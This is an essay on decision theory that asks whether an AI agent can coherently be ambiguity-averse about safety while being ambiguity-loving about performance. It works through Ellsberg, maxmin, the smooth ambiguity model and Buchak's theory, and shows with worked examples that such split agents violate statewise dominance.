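# Can a coherent AI agent be ambiguity-averse about some values and not others?

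## What would it mean to be ambiguity-averse about only some values?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose chances are known over options whose chances are unknown. Economists have studied it in people since the 1960s. It also appeals to designers of artificial agents, because these agents will often act where nobody can reliably estimate how likely something is to go wrong. But an agent that assumes the worst about everything will hardly ever try anything new, so a designer may want it to be cautious about only some things. For example, when the chances are unknown, the agent could assume the worst about harm and the best about success at its task. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, addresses whether such an agent's choices can be consistent with one another.

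Engineers already build agents that come close to being ambiguity-averse about only some values. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, describe an agent that keeps an estimate of reward that errs high and an estimate of safety that errs low, then picks the most rewarding policy among those whose safety estimate clears a threshold. The high reward estimates push it to explore, and the low safety estimates keep it above the threshold while it is still learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also combine optimistic exploration with pessimism about safety, which they judge by the worst model in a set of plausible ones. By contrast, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026)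 is pessimistic about everything that follows a novel situation and does not start exploring on its own.

In Kitamura and colleagues' method, safety is a limit that the agent never weighs against reward. But much of what people want from an agent requires weighing the two, such as accepting a short delay for a little less danger. An agent that trades safety against performance must combine both attitudes to ambiguity in one set of preferences, and those preferences may not be coherent.

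### Ellsberg's two urns

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities, and ambiguity when it knows them only in part or not at all. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) argued that this difference affects how reasonable people choose. He thought that under ambiguity, many of them act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than it is by their best estimate, even though they do not expect the worst.

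Ellsberg's simplest case uses two urns of red and black balls. Urn I holds 100 balls in an unknown proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the winning colour. Ellsberg reported that most people do not mind which colour wins, whichever urn they draw from, but that they would rather draw from Urn II whether the winning colour is red or black.

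No single probability r of drawing red from Urn I can account for both choices. A player who prefers to bet on red from Urn II, where red and black each have a chance of one half, must put r below one half. A player who prefers to bet on black from Urn II must put 1 − r below one half, and so r above it. A small minority choose Urn I both times, which would also require r to be both above and below one half. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their handbook chapter *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call choices like the majority's ambiguity-averse and choices like the minority's ambiguity-loving; a player who is indifferent between the urns is ambiguity-neutral.

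The result holds even when people have a little information about the urn. Ellsberg supposed that the player had first drawn a small sample from Urn I, one red ball and one black, and found that people's reluctance fell somewhat but the pattern remained. He thought ambiguity depended on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and whether it agrees. He expected it to arise outside gambling too, such as in the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

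Later evidence suggests that the typical person is only mildly ambiguity-averse. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed the choices of 154 people who divided a budget among three assets, one with a known one-in-three chance of paying and two with unknown chances. The best-fitting measure of attitude was just on the averse side of neutral. About 43 per cent of the subjects were better described by a model that weighs worst and best cases, and about 45 per cent by a single fixed probability distribution. At least one language model is far more averse. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, a choice between a known 50/50 bet and a matched bet with unknown odds. It showed strong ambiguity aversion, although it came close to maximising expected value when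 the probabilities were stated. Each study used only one kind of prize, so neither tests whether the attitude changes with the value at stake.

### States, prospects and the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg was challenging the theory that the American statistician Leonard Savage had published in 1954. In Savage's framework, a state of the world settles everything the agent is unsure about, and a prospect (Savage called it an "act") lists the outcome in each state. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns a numerical utility to each outcome and a probability to each state. For each prospect, it multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome in that state and adds up the products. It then chooses the prospect with the highest total. Savage proved that any agent whose preferences obey a short list of postulates behaves as if it maximised expected utility with a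 single probability distribution over the states.

That proof relies heavily on the sure-thing principle, which says that if two prospects give the same outcome in some state, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. The argument for it is that if the state occurs, the choice makes no difference, and if the state does not occur, neither does the shared outcome.

Ellsberg tested the principle directly with a third urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

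| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose red over black, and then choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The second pair differs from the first only by adding the same yellow prize to both bets, so the sure-thing principle forbids the switch. But an ambiguity-averse person has a reason to switch. Adding yellow to black turns an unknown chance into a known chance of two thirds, while adding it to red turns a known chance of one third into an unknown chance between one third and one. The yellow prize is therefore worth more to this person when combined with the black prize than with the red one.

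Such a person acts on a set of distributions, which Ellsberg called "reasonable", rather than on a single one. Here this set, known as the prior set, contains every distribution that gives red one third and splits the other two thirds between black and yellow. The crudest way to get choices from it is to calculate each prospect's expected utility under every distribution in the set and rank prospects by the lowest figure (maxmin) or the highest (maxmax). Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a shorter survey with the same title as the handbook chapter, shows that maxmin reproduces the common answers. If the prize is worth 1, the lowest expected utility is one third for red and zero for black, but two thirds for "black or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow". Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized maxmin, while the theories of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji and of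 Lara Buchak use graded weights instead of a single worst case.

### One plant, two ways of scoring

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and can install new control software. In state 1 the software suits the plant's old valves, and in state 2 it does not. The agent knows only that the probability of state 1 is from 0.2 to 0.8, and its prior set contains every distribution in that range. Outcomes are measured in units of safety and performance. Under certainty the agent trades these one for one, so 6 units of safety and 4 of performance are as good as 4 of safety and 6 of performance. A designer who thinks safety matters more can change this exchange rate, but that changes how much the agent cares about safety without changing its attitude to unknown probabilities.

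Let the software bring 10 units of safety and 6 of performance in state 1, and nothing of either in state 2.

Under overall evaluation, the agent first combines the values within each state, which gives 16 units in state 1 and 0 in state 2. It then applies one attitude to the totals. A pessimist takes the lowest expected total, 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and an optimist takes the highest, 0.8 × 16 = 12.8.

Under value-by-value evaluation, the agent scores safety and performance separately, each with its own attitude to ambiguity, and adds the two scores. The mixed design requires the split agent, which uses maxmin for safety and maxmax for performance. It scores the software's safety at 0.2 × 10 = 2 and its performance at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, for a total of 6.8.

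In general, write s₁ and s₂ for a prospect's safety in the two states, f₁ and f₂ for its performance, and q for the chance of state 1. With q running from 0.2 to 0.8,

- split score = min [q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₂] + max [q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₂]
- overall pessimistic score = min [q·(s₁ + f₁) + (1 − q)·(s₂ + f₂)]

| Way of scoring the software | Chance of state 1 used for safety | Chance of state 1 used for performance | Score |
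|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected utility at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Overall, optimistic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Split agent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |

If the alternative is a routine repair worth 5 units in either state, the overall pessimist prefers the repair and the split agent installs the software.

The two middle columns of the table show what is peculiar about the split agent. The software's safety and performance depend on the same fact about the valves, but the split agent treats that fact as unlikely when it counts safety and as likely when it counts performance. No distribution in its prior set gives both numbers. The overall pessimist, by contrast, uses a single distribution to score any one prospect.

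### What the caution attaches to

The split agent's caution depends on the value at stake, as a simple bet shows. Suppose the agent can win 10 units of either safety or performance by betting on state 1 or on the toss of a fair coin. The coin scores 5 for either prize. State 1 scores 2 when the prize is safety and 8 when it is performance, so the agent bets on the coin for safety and on state 1 for performance. In Ellsberg's terms, it chooses as the majority does when the prize is safety and as the minority does when the prize is performance.

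This also violates one of Savage's postulates, P4 in Ellsberg's numbering, which says that the event on which an agent prefers to stake a prize must not depend on the prize. An agent that applies maxmin overall violates the sure-thing principle but satisfies P4, because it ranks simple bets by their lowest chance of winning, whatever the prize. It would take the coin both times. The split agent therefore gives up P4, which ambiguity aversion as such does not require it to give up.

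Caution can also depend on the source of uncertainty, meaning a group of events produced by one mechanism, such as an urn or a physical process. Ellsberg's players, for example, always play for the same $100 prize, but their attitude changes with the urn. Similarly, some models of choice allow a plant controller to be wary about the chemistry of its valves but relaxed about customer demand. The controller would then also be wary about performance wherever performance depends on the valves. In the software example everything depends on the valves, so an attitude to the source applies equally to both values.

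Finally, caution can depend on the size or sign of the outcome. Tak and colleagues cite evidence that people become more ambiguity-averse as the stakes rise. This is easy to mistake for caution about safety, since harm tends to be a large loss and success at a task a moderate gain. If a controller guarded against explosions but took chances on output, an observer could not tell whether its caution depended on safety being involved or on the size or sign of the outcome. The observer could distinguish the two by testing the controller on small safety gains and large performance losses. The split agent would still be pessimistic about a tenth of a unit of safety and hopeful about avoiding a ruinous loss of output.

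### Tests of coherence

A test of coherence checks an agent's choices against its own preferences, so it doesn't measure whether those preferences are good. Three such tests matter for the split agent.

*Statewise dominance* requires an agent never to choose a prospect if, in every state, it ranks that prospect's outcome below the outcome of another available prospect. The plant controller ranks outcomes by the sum of safety and performance. If one prospect has a lower sum than another in both state 1 and state 2, the controller must not choose it over the other, however likely it thinks each state is. Ellsberg listed the rejection of dominated options as "noncontroversial" in the same article that attacked the sure-thing principle, and the usual choices in his urn problems do not violate statewise dominance.

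*Dynamic consistency* requires that the plan an agent prefers beforehand is still the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Siniscalchi points out that the sure-thing principle is much of what ties preferences before a piece of news to preferences after it. An agent that violates the principle may reverse its ranking of two prospects after learning that some ambiguous event has happened. Whether it does so depends on how it revises its prior set and on whether it obeys consequentialism, the requirement that choice after learning something depends only on what can still happen.

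An agent fails the test of *freedom from sure loss* if someone can offer it a series of trades, each of which it willingly accepts, that together leave it worse off in every state than refusing them all. An agent might pass the dominance test on every single choice and still fail this one, because the loss can build up across choices that each look acceptable alone.

Theorists disagree about which of these rationality requires, and about what would settle the question. According to Moscati's *Ellsberg 1961* (2024), Savage held that a postulate is rational for people who, on reflection, want to conform to it, and he did not claim to derive his postulates from logic. Ellsberg accepted that standard and tested the sure-thing principle against it by presenting his urn problems to the leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the principle, Jacob Marschak violated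 it cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa tended to violate it, felt guilty and went back to think again. Savage himself violated it and stood by his choices. Ellsberg also considered people who deliberately picked the more ambiguous urn no less reasonable than those who avoided it. If he was right, neither the split agent's pessimism nor its optimism is irrational on its own, and any special fault must come from combining them.

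In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) reject the premise that ambiguity aversion is rational. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept agents that respond to irrelevant sunk costs and avoid information, which most economists would call absurd. Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that urn bets are too narrow a setting for judging why a reasonable agent might want to be sensitive to ambiguity. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection is sound, it applies equally to agents that are ambiguity-averse about all their values and agents that are averse about only some. Defenders would find an objection based on statewise dominance harder to dismiss, because they have already given up the sure-thing principle, and with it an easy guarantee of dynamic consistency, but have had no comparable reason to give up dominance.

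## How do the three main theories treat uncertainty, and can each be split by value?

The split agent in the chemical plant judges each option by its lowest expected safety and its highest expected performance. These are the most extreme attitudes possible given its set of priors. Machina and Siniscalchi describe about a dozen families of models of ambiguity aversion, many of which allow milder attitudes. Three theories are enough to show what a designer can adjust: maxmin, the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, and Buchak's theory of risk.

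The three theories can be compared on a single bet that pays 100 units in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The units are either all safety or all performance. The agent still trades the two values one for one under certainty, so its utility is the number of units. An expected-utility maximiser that gives the states even odds would value both versions of the bet at 50.

### Maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, found the conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maxmin. For an agent with utility u and prior set C, a prospect X has the score

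- maxmin score = the minimum, over all distributions P in C, of E_P[u(X)]

where E_P is the expectation under P.

In their framework, an agent can mix prospects. To mix X and Y equally, it tosses a fair coin in whichever state occurs and takes what X gives there on heads and what Y gives there on tails. The usual independence axiom, which takes the place of the sure-thing principle here, requires an agent that prefers X to Y to keep that preference when both are mixed with any third prospect in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, which they call certainty-independence, requires this only when the third prospect gives the same thing in every state.

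The plant example shows why they weakened independence. With chances between 0.2 and 0.8, a bet on state 1 and a bet on state 2 each score 20. If each is mixed equally with a bet on state 2, the bet on state 1 becomes a hedge, worth 50 in expectation whichever state occurs, so it scores 50. The bet on state 2 is unchanged and still scores 20. Full independence would require the two mixtures to score the same, because the original bets did. Mixing with a sure amount cannot produce a hedge, because it shrinks both bets by the same factor and adds the same constant to each.

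A second axiom, uncertainty aversion, makes the agent value hedges. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it must find any mixture of them at least as good as either. The other, more familiar axioms require the agent to rank all prospects consistently, have no sudden jumps in preference, not be indifferent between everything, and satisfy monotonicity, which means that if X's outcome is at least as good as Y's in every state, then X is at least as good as Y. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 version, as in the earlier one, an agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when it uses maxmin with some utility function and some prior set. Its choices determine the set uniquely and the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit.

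Monotonicity is also why the theory evaluates outcomes as a whole. In the proof, it ensures that a prospect's score depends only on how good its outcome is in each state. If outcomes are bundles of safety and performance, the utility function must turn each bundle into one number before the agent looks for the worst distribution. A bet that yields 100 units of safety and a bet that yields 100 units of performance produce the same numbers, so both get a maxmin score of 20.

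Maxmax reverses uncertainty aversion. It scores either bet at 80, but it scores the hedge at only 50, so an optimist turns the hedge down. Between the two lies a weighted mixture, known as α-maxmin:

- α-maxmin score = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

This comes to 80 − 60α for the bet, or 35 when α is three quarters. Such an agent weighs the best and worst cases in the same proportions for safety as for performance.

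A designer can split the theory by giving each value its own α, applying the formula to safety and performance separately, and adding the results. Setting α to 1 for safety and 0 for performance gives the split agent from the plant example, which scores the safety bet at 20 and the performance bet at 80. Setting α to 3/4 for safety and 1/4 for performance changes those scores to 35 and 65.

The split agent keeps some of the original axioms. It still ranks every prospect, and it satisfies certainty-independence because adding a sure amount of either value raises the lowest and highest expectations equally. It gives up uncertainty aversion about performance because it is optimistic about that value. It also violates monotonicity, since it scores one bet at 20 and another at 80 even though it considers their outcomes equally good in each state. Monotonicity is close to statewise dominance, so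 the agent may violate that as well.

### The smooth model

Maxmin makes it hard to adjust an agent's caution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) objected in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* that the prior set mixes what an agent believes with how cautious it is. An agent with a wide set may know very little, or it may know a good deal and be very wary. If the set reflects beliefs alone, the agent's caution is fixed at the maximum, because the agent considers only the worst case. A designer could exploit this mixing by giving the agent the wide set for safety and even odds for performance, which would score the two bets at 20 and 50, but the agent would then hold two different beliefs about the same valves.

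Their own model, which appeared in its final form in 2005, keeps beliefs and attitude apart. Suppose two engineers have inspected the valves. One puts the chance of state 1 at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and the agent trusts them equally. It therefore has a second-order probability, written μ, that gives each engineer's distribution a weight of one half. The agent calculates the prospect's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ (phi) to each result, and averages:

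- smooth score = the sum, over all distributions P, of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(X)])

The bet's two expected utilities are 20 and 80. If φ is a straight line, only their average matters, and the agent maximises expected utility with even odds. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as it rises, the spread between 20 and 80 lowers the score and the agent is ambiguity-averse. If φ is convex, so that it steepens as it rises, the spread raises the score and the agent is ambiguity-loving.

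Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ by comparing lotteries with known odds to bets on which distribution is right, such as a bet on which engineer is better informed. The agent maximises expected utility in both cases, but it has a separate utility function for each and may be more risk-averse in one than in the other. A concave φ means that it is more cautious about which engineer to believe than about a coin toss with the same odds. A further axiom links these gambles to ordinary prospects. For each distribution, the agent finds the sure amount it would value as much as the prospect if it knew that distribution was right. It then treats the prospect as a bet that pays those amounts. The model therefore violates the sure-thing principle only where the agent is unsure which probabilities apply.

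The linking axiom also rules out a different attitude for each value. The safety bet and the performance bet are each worth 20 if one engineer is right and 80 if the other is, so the agent must rank them equally. The model lets φ be concave at some levels of utility and convex at others, so an agent could be wary when expected totals are low and hopeful when they are high. But its attitude would depend on the total, not on which value produced it.

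In the split version, each value has its own φ, while μ stays the same:

- split smooth score = φₛ⁻¹(average of φₛ(expected safety)) + φ_f⁻¹(average of φ_f(expected performance))

Here φₛ is the function for safety, φ_f is the function for performance, and the averages use the weights in μ. The inverse functions turn each average back into units. The split agent needs this step because averages taken with two different functions are on different scales and cannot sensibly be added. The step is unnecessary in the original model, where undoing the single φ leaves the ranking unchanged.

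If φₛ is the square root function, the agent averages √20 and √80 to get about 6.71, then squares that average to score the safety bet at 45. If φ_f is the square function, the agent averages 20² and 80² to get 3,400, then takes the square root to score the performance bet at about 58.3. Both scores are much closer to 50 than the 20 and 80 that the maxmin split gives.

A designer who wants more caution can choose a more sharply curved function. Klibanoff and colleagues single out φ(x) = −(1/k)e^(−kx), for which ambiguity aversion stays constant as utility rises. The safety bet scores 45.6 when k is 0.01, 26.9 when k is 0.1, and 20.7 when k is 1. As k grows without limit, the score approaches the 20 that maxmin gives, so maxmin is in this sense the case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

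### Epstein's urns

A designer can set φ and μ independently only if the two are really separate. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argued that in an important sense they are not. He imagined two urns. The construction urn holds three balls, one labelled r and the others labelled b or g in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from it and fills the colour urn according to the label. If the label is r, the colour urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the colour urn gets one red and two blue, and if it is g, one red and two green. An agent can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball drawn from the colour urn.

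Epstein thought that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices about the colours should also make them about the labels. But if the states are the three colours, a bet on the label is a bet on which distribution is right, and the smooth model requires expected utility for such bets. Epstein added that if the urns deserve different treatment, it should be the opposite of what the model requires, because the agent knows less about the labels. Blue has at least a one-in-nine chance of being drawn, whereas the construction urn may contain no b.

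Epstein then varied the case to test whether φ measures attitude alone. In the new version, the construction urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the agent learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 g. This news makes the urn less ambiguous, so a bet on blue should become more attractive. But the agent had no reason to favour b or g before or after the news, so μ stays the same. Only a change in φ could explain the new preference, yet φ is supposed to be a trait that stays the same across situations. Economists had been using urn experiments to estimate φ for models of asset markets, and Epstein saw no justification for this practice.

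Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's states leave out information that the agent has. Each state should record both the label and the colour, and each distribution then corresponds to a possible mix of labels in the construction urn. In their example, the urn has six balls, two of them labelled r, so there are five possible mixes, from four b and no g to no b and four g. Across these mixes, the chance of drawing b falls from two thirds to zero, and the chance of drawing blue falls from five ninths to one ninth. The chances of r and red stay at one third. If the agent treats b and g symmetrically, any strictly concave φ produces Ellsberg's choices for both urns, and stronger aversion for the labels, as Epstein wanted. Learning that the urn contains at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme mixes, which changes μ but not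 φ.

Epstein had anticipated the use of a larger set of states, and objected that if the construction urn existed only in the agent's mind, nobody could refute the assumption of expected utility on bets about distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that the assumption can be tested wherever the urns are physical, and that a model may have some implications that cannot be tested in every setting. Their reply resolves the case as Epstein described it, but it moves the assumption up a level, since bets on the mix in the construction urn must still satisfy the sure-thing principle.

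This dispute matters less for an artificial agent than it does in economics, because a designer can write μ and φ into the agent rather than infer them from its choices. Epstein also accepted that the model can compare two individuals who have the same beliefs but different φ. The split agent makes the same comparison between two of its own values, so his objection does not count against splitting. The objection does apply to a designer who tunes φ on simple test problems and expects the same degree of caution in a chemical plant. According to Klibanoff and colleagues, that can work if the states include all the information the agent relies on.

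In Epstein's other experiment, two urns each hold 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportions, and people who have never been in contact fill them separately. An agent can bet on red from urn 1, bet on red from urn 2, or toss a coin to choose between these bets. Epstein held that the coin should add no value, because neither bet hedges the other. But if the agent mixes each bet equally with a bet on blue from urn 1, the bet on red from urn 1 becomes a 50–50 lottery, while the bet on red from urn 2 remains ambiguous. An ambiguity-averse agent should then prefer the lottery. Maxmin lets an agent judge both that the coin adds no value and that the lottery is better, but the smooth model with a concave φ does not.

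Klibanoff and colleagues rejected the judgement about the coin. Mixing the bets halves the agent's exposure to each urn, and they compared this to diversifying across independent risks. They cited an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which strictly ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the mixture.

A split agent that uses the square-root φ for safety and the squaring φ for performance would spread its safety bets and concentrate its performance bets. Suppose two plants have unrelated valve problems, and the chance of state 1 in each is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal weight. With the square-root φ, a bet of 100 units of safety on one plant scores 45, and 50 units on each scores about 47.5. With the squaring φ, 100 units of performance on one plant scores 58.3, and 50 on each scores 54.3. The maxmin split agent would be indifferent between spreading and concentrating either kind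 of bet, since spreading leaves the lowest and highest expectations at 20 and 80.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

An agent may also be cautious when it knows the odds. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak distinguishes two reasons for preferring a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing each extra dollar less than the last. Buchak holds that this is wrong about Bob, whose caution concerns the gamble as a whole.

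Her theory gives the agent a risk function r, which turns the probability p of doing better into a weight. For a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y,

- risk-weighted score = u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

where p is the probability of y. The function never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, such as p², the agent gives less weight to the chance of improving on the worst outcome and is risk-averse in Buchak's sense. If r is concave, the agent is risk-seeking.

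For gambles with more outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next best, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better of the two. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability one half, and $2 or $4 with probability one quarter each. If utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = $1.375, compared with an expected value of $2. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes the same rule by giving each outcome a weight that depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better.

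Buchak's evidence that people weigh chances this way includes a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak's theory fits both choices if, for example, $5 million is twice as good as $1 million and r(p) = p². If $1 million counts as 1, the first two gambles score 0.02 and 0.0121, while the sure million scores 1 and the gamble against it scores 0.9901.

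Buchak weakens the axiom about trade-offs between states. Suppose that making heads $10 better exactly makes up for making tails $20 worse. In expected utility theory, the value of an improvement cannot depend on whether it comes in the better or the worse state of the gamble. Buchak requires this only between gambles that rank the states in the same order, a condition called comonotonic trade-off consistency. Her example uses four pairs of gambles on a fair coin, which an agent with linear utility and r(½) = ⅓ scores as follows.

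| First gamble (heads, tails) | Second gamble (heads, tails) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | $0, $170 | 56.7 and 56.7 |
| $110, $150 | $100, $170 | 123.3 and 123.3 |
| $10, $50 | $0, $70 | 23.3 and 23.3 |
| $110, $50 | $100, $70 | 70 and 80 |

In the first three pairs, heads is the worse side of every gamble, so an extra $10 on heads raises the minimum. In the last pair, heads is the better side, so the same $10 does less good. Expected utility theory would require the agent to be indifferent in the last pair too.

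Buchak's agent does not overestimate the chance of the bad outcome. Another of her axioms ensures that the agent assigns each event one stable probability, whatever it stands to gain or lose. In her account, the risk function reflects how willing the agent is to risk something worse for a chance of something better, and is neither a belief nor a desire.

This theory gives the agent exact probabilities, so it covers risk but not ambiguity. It applies to the plant only if the agent settles on a single probability for state 1. Klibanoff and colleagues note that their model could use a rule of this kind for lotteries with known odds, so an agent could use φ for ambiguity and a risk function for risk.

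A designer can split Buchak's theory by giving safety and performance separate risk functions and adding the two scores. If the chance of state 1 is one half, the safety bet scores 25 under r(p) = p², and the performance bet scores 75 under r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². Unlike the maxmin split agent, this agent uses the same chance of state 1 in both calculations, and only the weights differ.

Buchak's original theory again has one attitude, because the risk function applies to steps in overall utility. Splitting it by value also changes what counts as the worst outcome. The original theory puts a gamble's outcomes in one order from worst to best, while a split agent has a separate order for each value. These orders may conflict, for example when state 1 brings the most performance and the least safety.

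The table compares the split versions of the theories. The last column shows scores for the plant's control software, which has 10 units of safety and 6 of performance in state 1.

| Split version | Chance of state 1 | Safety bet | Performance bet | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin and maxmax | Anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 6.8 |
| α of ¾ for safety, ¼ for performance | Anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 | 35 | 65 | 7.4 |
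| Smooth, square root and square | 0.2 or 0.8, equally weighted | 45 | 58.3 | 8.0 |
| Risk-weighted, p² and 1 − (1 − p)² | Known to be 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 7.0 |

All four agents would install the software in preference to the routine repair worth 5 units.

### Must one risk function govern every choice?

Buchak proves that an agent that satisfies her axioms has exactly one risk function, which applies to all its choices. In *On Risk and Rationality* (2014), Armendt asked what justifies this uniformity. He compared it to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the posted speed limit however they like, as long as they always do so in the same way. Such a law is more lenient than one that enforces the limit, just as Buchak's theory is more lenient than expected utility theory, which allows only r(p) = p. But Armendt thought it was still natural to ask why the departure must always be the same.

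His example has two gambles with the same odds. One gains or loses 10 units of utility, about the value of an unexpected $100. The other gains or loses a billion units, and losing a billion is something like a slow death by torture. With even odds and r(p) = p², the small gamble scores −5 and the large one −500 million, so the agent marks both down in proportion to their stakes. Someone might want to be more cautious about the large gamble and use p³ for it, which would lower its score to −750 million. The utilities already account for how bad the outcomes are, so that cannot be the source of the extra caution. Armendt asked whether this extra caution would be irrational, and suggested that sensitivity to risk might be "regional" instead of global.

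Armendt also pointed out that people treat gains and losses differently. They buy lottery tickets, which is risk-seeking about small chances of gain, and they buy insurance, which is risk-averse about small chances of loss. With larger probabilities the pattern reverses. They take a sure $490 over an even chance of $1,000, but they prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. No single risk function fits all of these choices, and Buchak does not try to make one fit. Armendt did not claim that every part of the pattern is rational, but he thought a defender of one global function should explain which parts are not.

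Armendt reports that Buchak gives a partial answer in her book. She suggests that regional risk functions would cast doubt on her first axiom, that the agent can compare any two gambles. If gambles in different regions were comparable, something would have to explain why different norms guide action in each region. Armendt doubts that comparability fully explains why there is a single risk function, and he does not think that an agent whose caution varies must be following several norms. The split agent supports his doubt about comparability, because it has two risk functions but can still compare any two gambles by their scores. It does, however, give up the requirement to treat equally good outcomes alike.

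Armendt's argument only partly supports the split agent, because he does not argue for applying two risk functions to the same gamble, as that agent does. He sorts whole gambles into regions, by the size of the stakes or by whether they involve gains or losses, and applies a single risk function to the overall utility of each gamble. An agent could follow his suggestion by using one function for gambles that affect only safety and another for gambles that affect only performance. But the control software affects both, so the agent would have to assign it to one of those regions or to a third with its own risk function.

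## Does such an agent choose options it ranks worse in every state?

The split agent scores a bet of 100 units at 20 when the units are safety and at 80 when they are performance. If the safety bet becomes slightly better in both states, the agent still chooses the performance bet, which violates statewise dominance.

Suppose prospect A yields 101 units of safety in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2, while prospect B yields 100 units of performance in state 1 and nothing in state 2. As before, the chance of state 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent trades safety and performance one for one under certainty.

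| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Split agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 safety | 1 safety | 0.2 × 101 + 0.8 × 1 = 21 |
| B | 100 performance | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |

The split agent chooses B, even though it prefers 101 units of safety to 100 of performance, and 1 unit of safety to nothing. In every state, it gets an outcome it ranks below the one A would have given it. No belief about the valves can justify this choice, because A's expected total is one unit higher than B's whatever the chance of state 1.

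The loss can be much larger than one unit. If A yielded 159 units of safety in state 1 and 59 in state 2, the agent would score it at 79 and still choose B, giving up 59 units in each state. Milder attitudes to ambiguity reduce the loss but do not remove it. The last column of the next table shows how many units of safety a designer would have to add to a 100-unit safety bet, in both states, before the agent liked it as much as B.

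| Split version | Score of A | Score of B | Units needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin and maxmax | 21 | 80 | 60 |
| α of ¾ for safety, ¼ for performance | 36 | 65 | 30 |
| Smooth, square root and square | 46.1 | 58.3 | 12.2 |
| Risk-weighted, p² and 1 − (1 − p)² | 26 | 75 | 50 |

The risk-weighted agent in the last row knows that the chance of state 1 is one half, so the fault does not depend on ambiguity.

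### The missed hedge

These examples suggest that the mistake comes from combining pessimism about one value with optimism about the other. An agent that scores the two values separately but is pessimistic about both gives A 21 and B 20, so it chooses correctly between them, although it makes a different mistake.

Suppose prospect C yields 100 units of safety in state 1 and 100 units of performance in state 2, for a total of 100 in either state. The doubly pessimistic agent assigns state 1 a probability of 0.2 when it scores safety and state 2 a probability of 0.2 when it scores performance, so each value contributes 20. It therefore scores C at 40 and prefers a guaranteed 50 units of safety, although it ranks that outcome below C's in both states.

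C yields one value exactly when it does not yield the other, so each value hedges the other. An agent that evaluates each value separately misses this hedge. An agent that is optimistic about both values makes the opposite error. It scores C at 80 + 80 = 160 and would turn down a sure 150 units of safety to get it.

| Way of scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, pessimistic about safety and optimistic about performance | 21 | 80 | 100 |
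| Separate, pessimistic about both | 21 | 20 | 40 |
| Separate, optimistic about both | 81 | 80 | 160 |
| Overall, pessimistic | 21 | 20 | 100 |
| Overall, optimistic | 81 | 80 | 100 |

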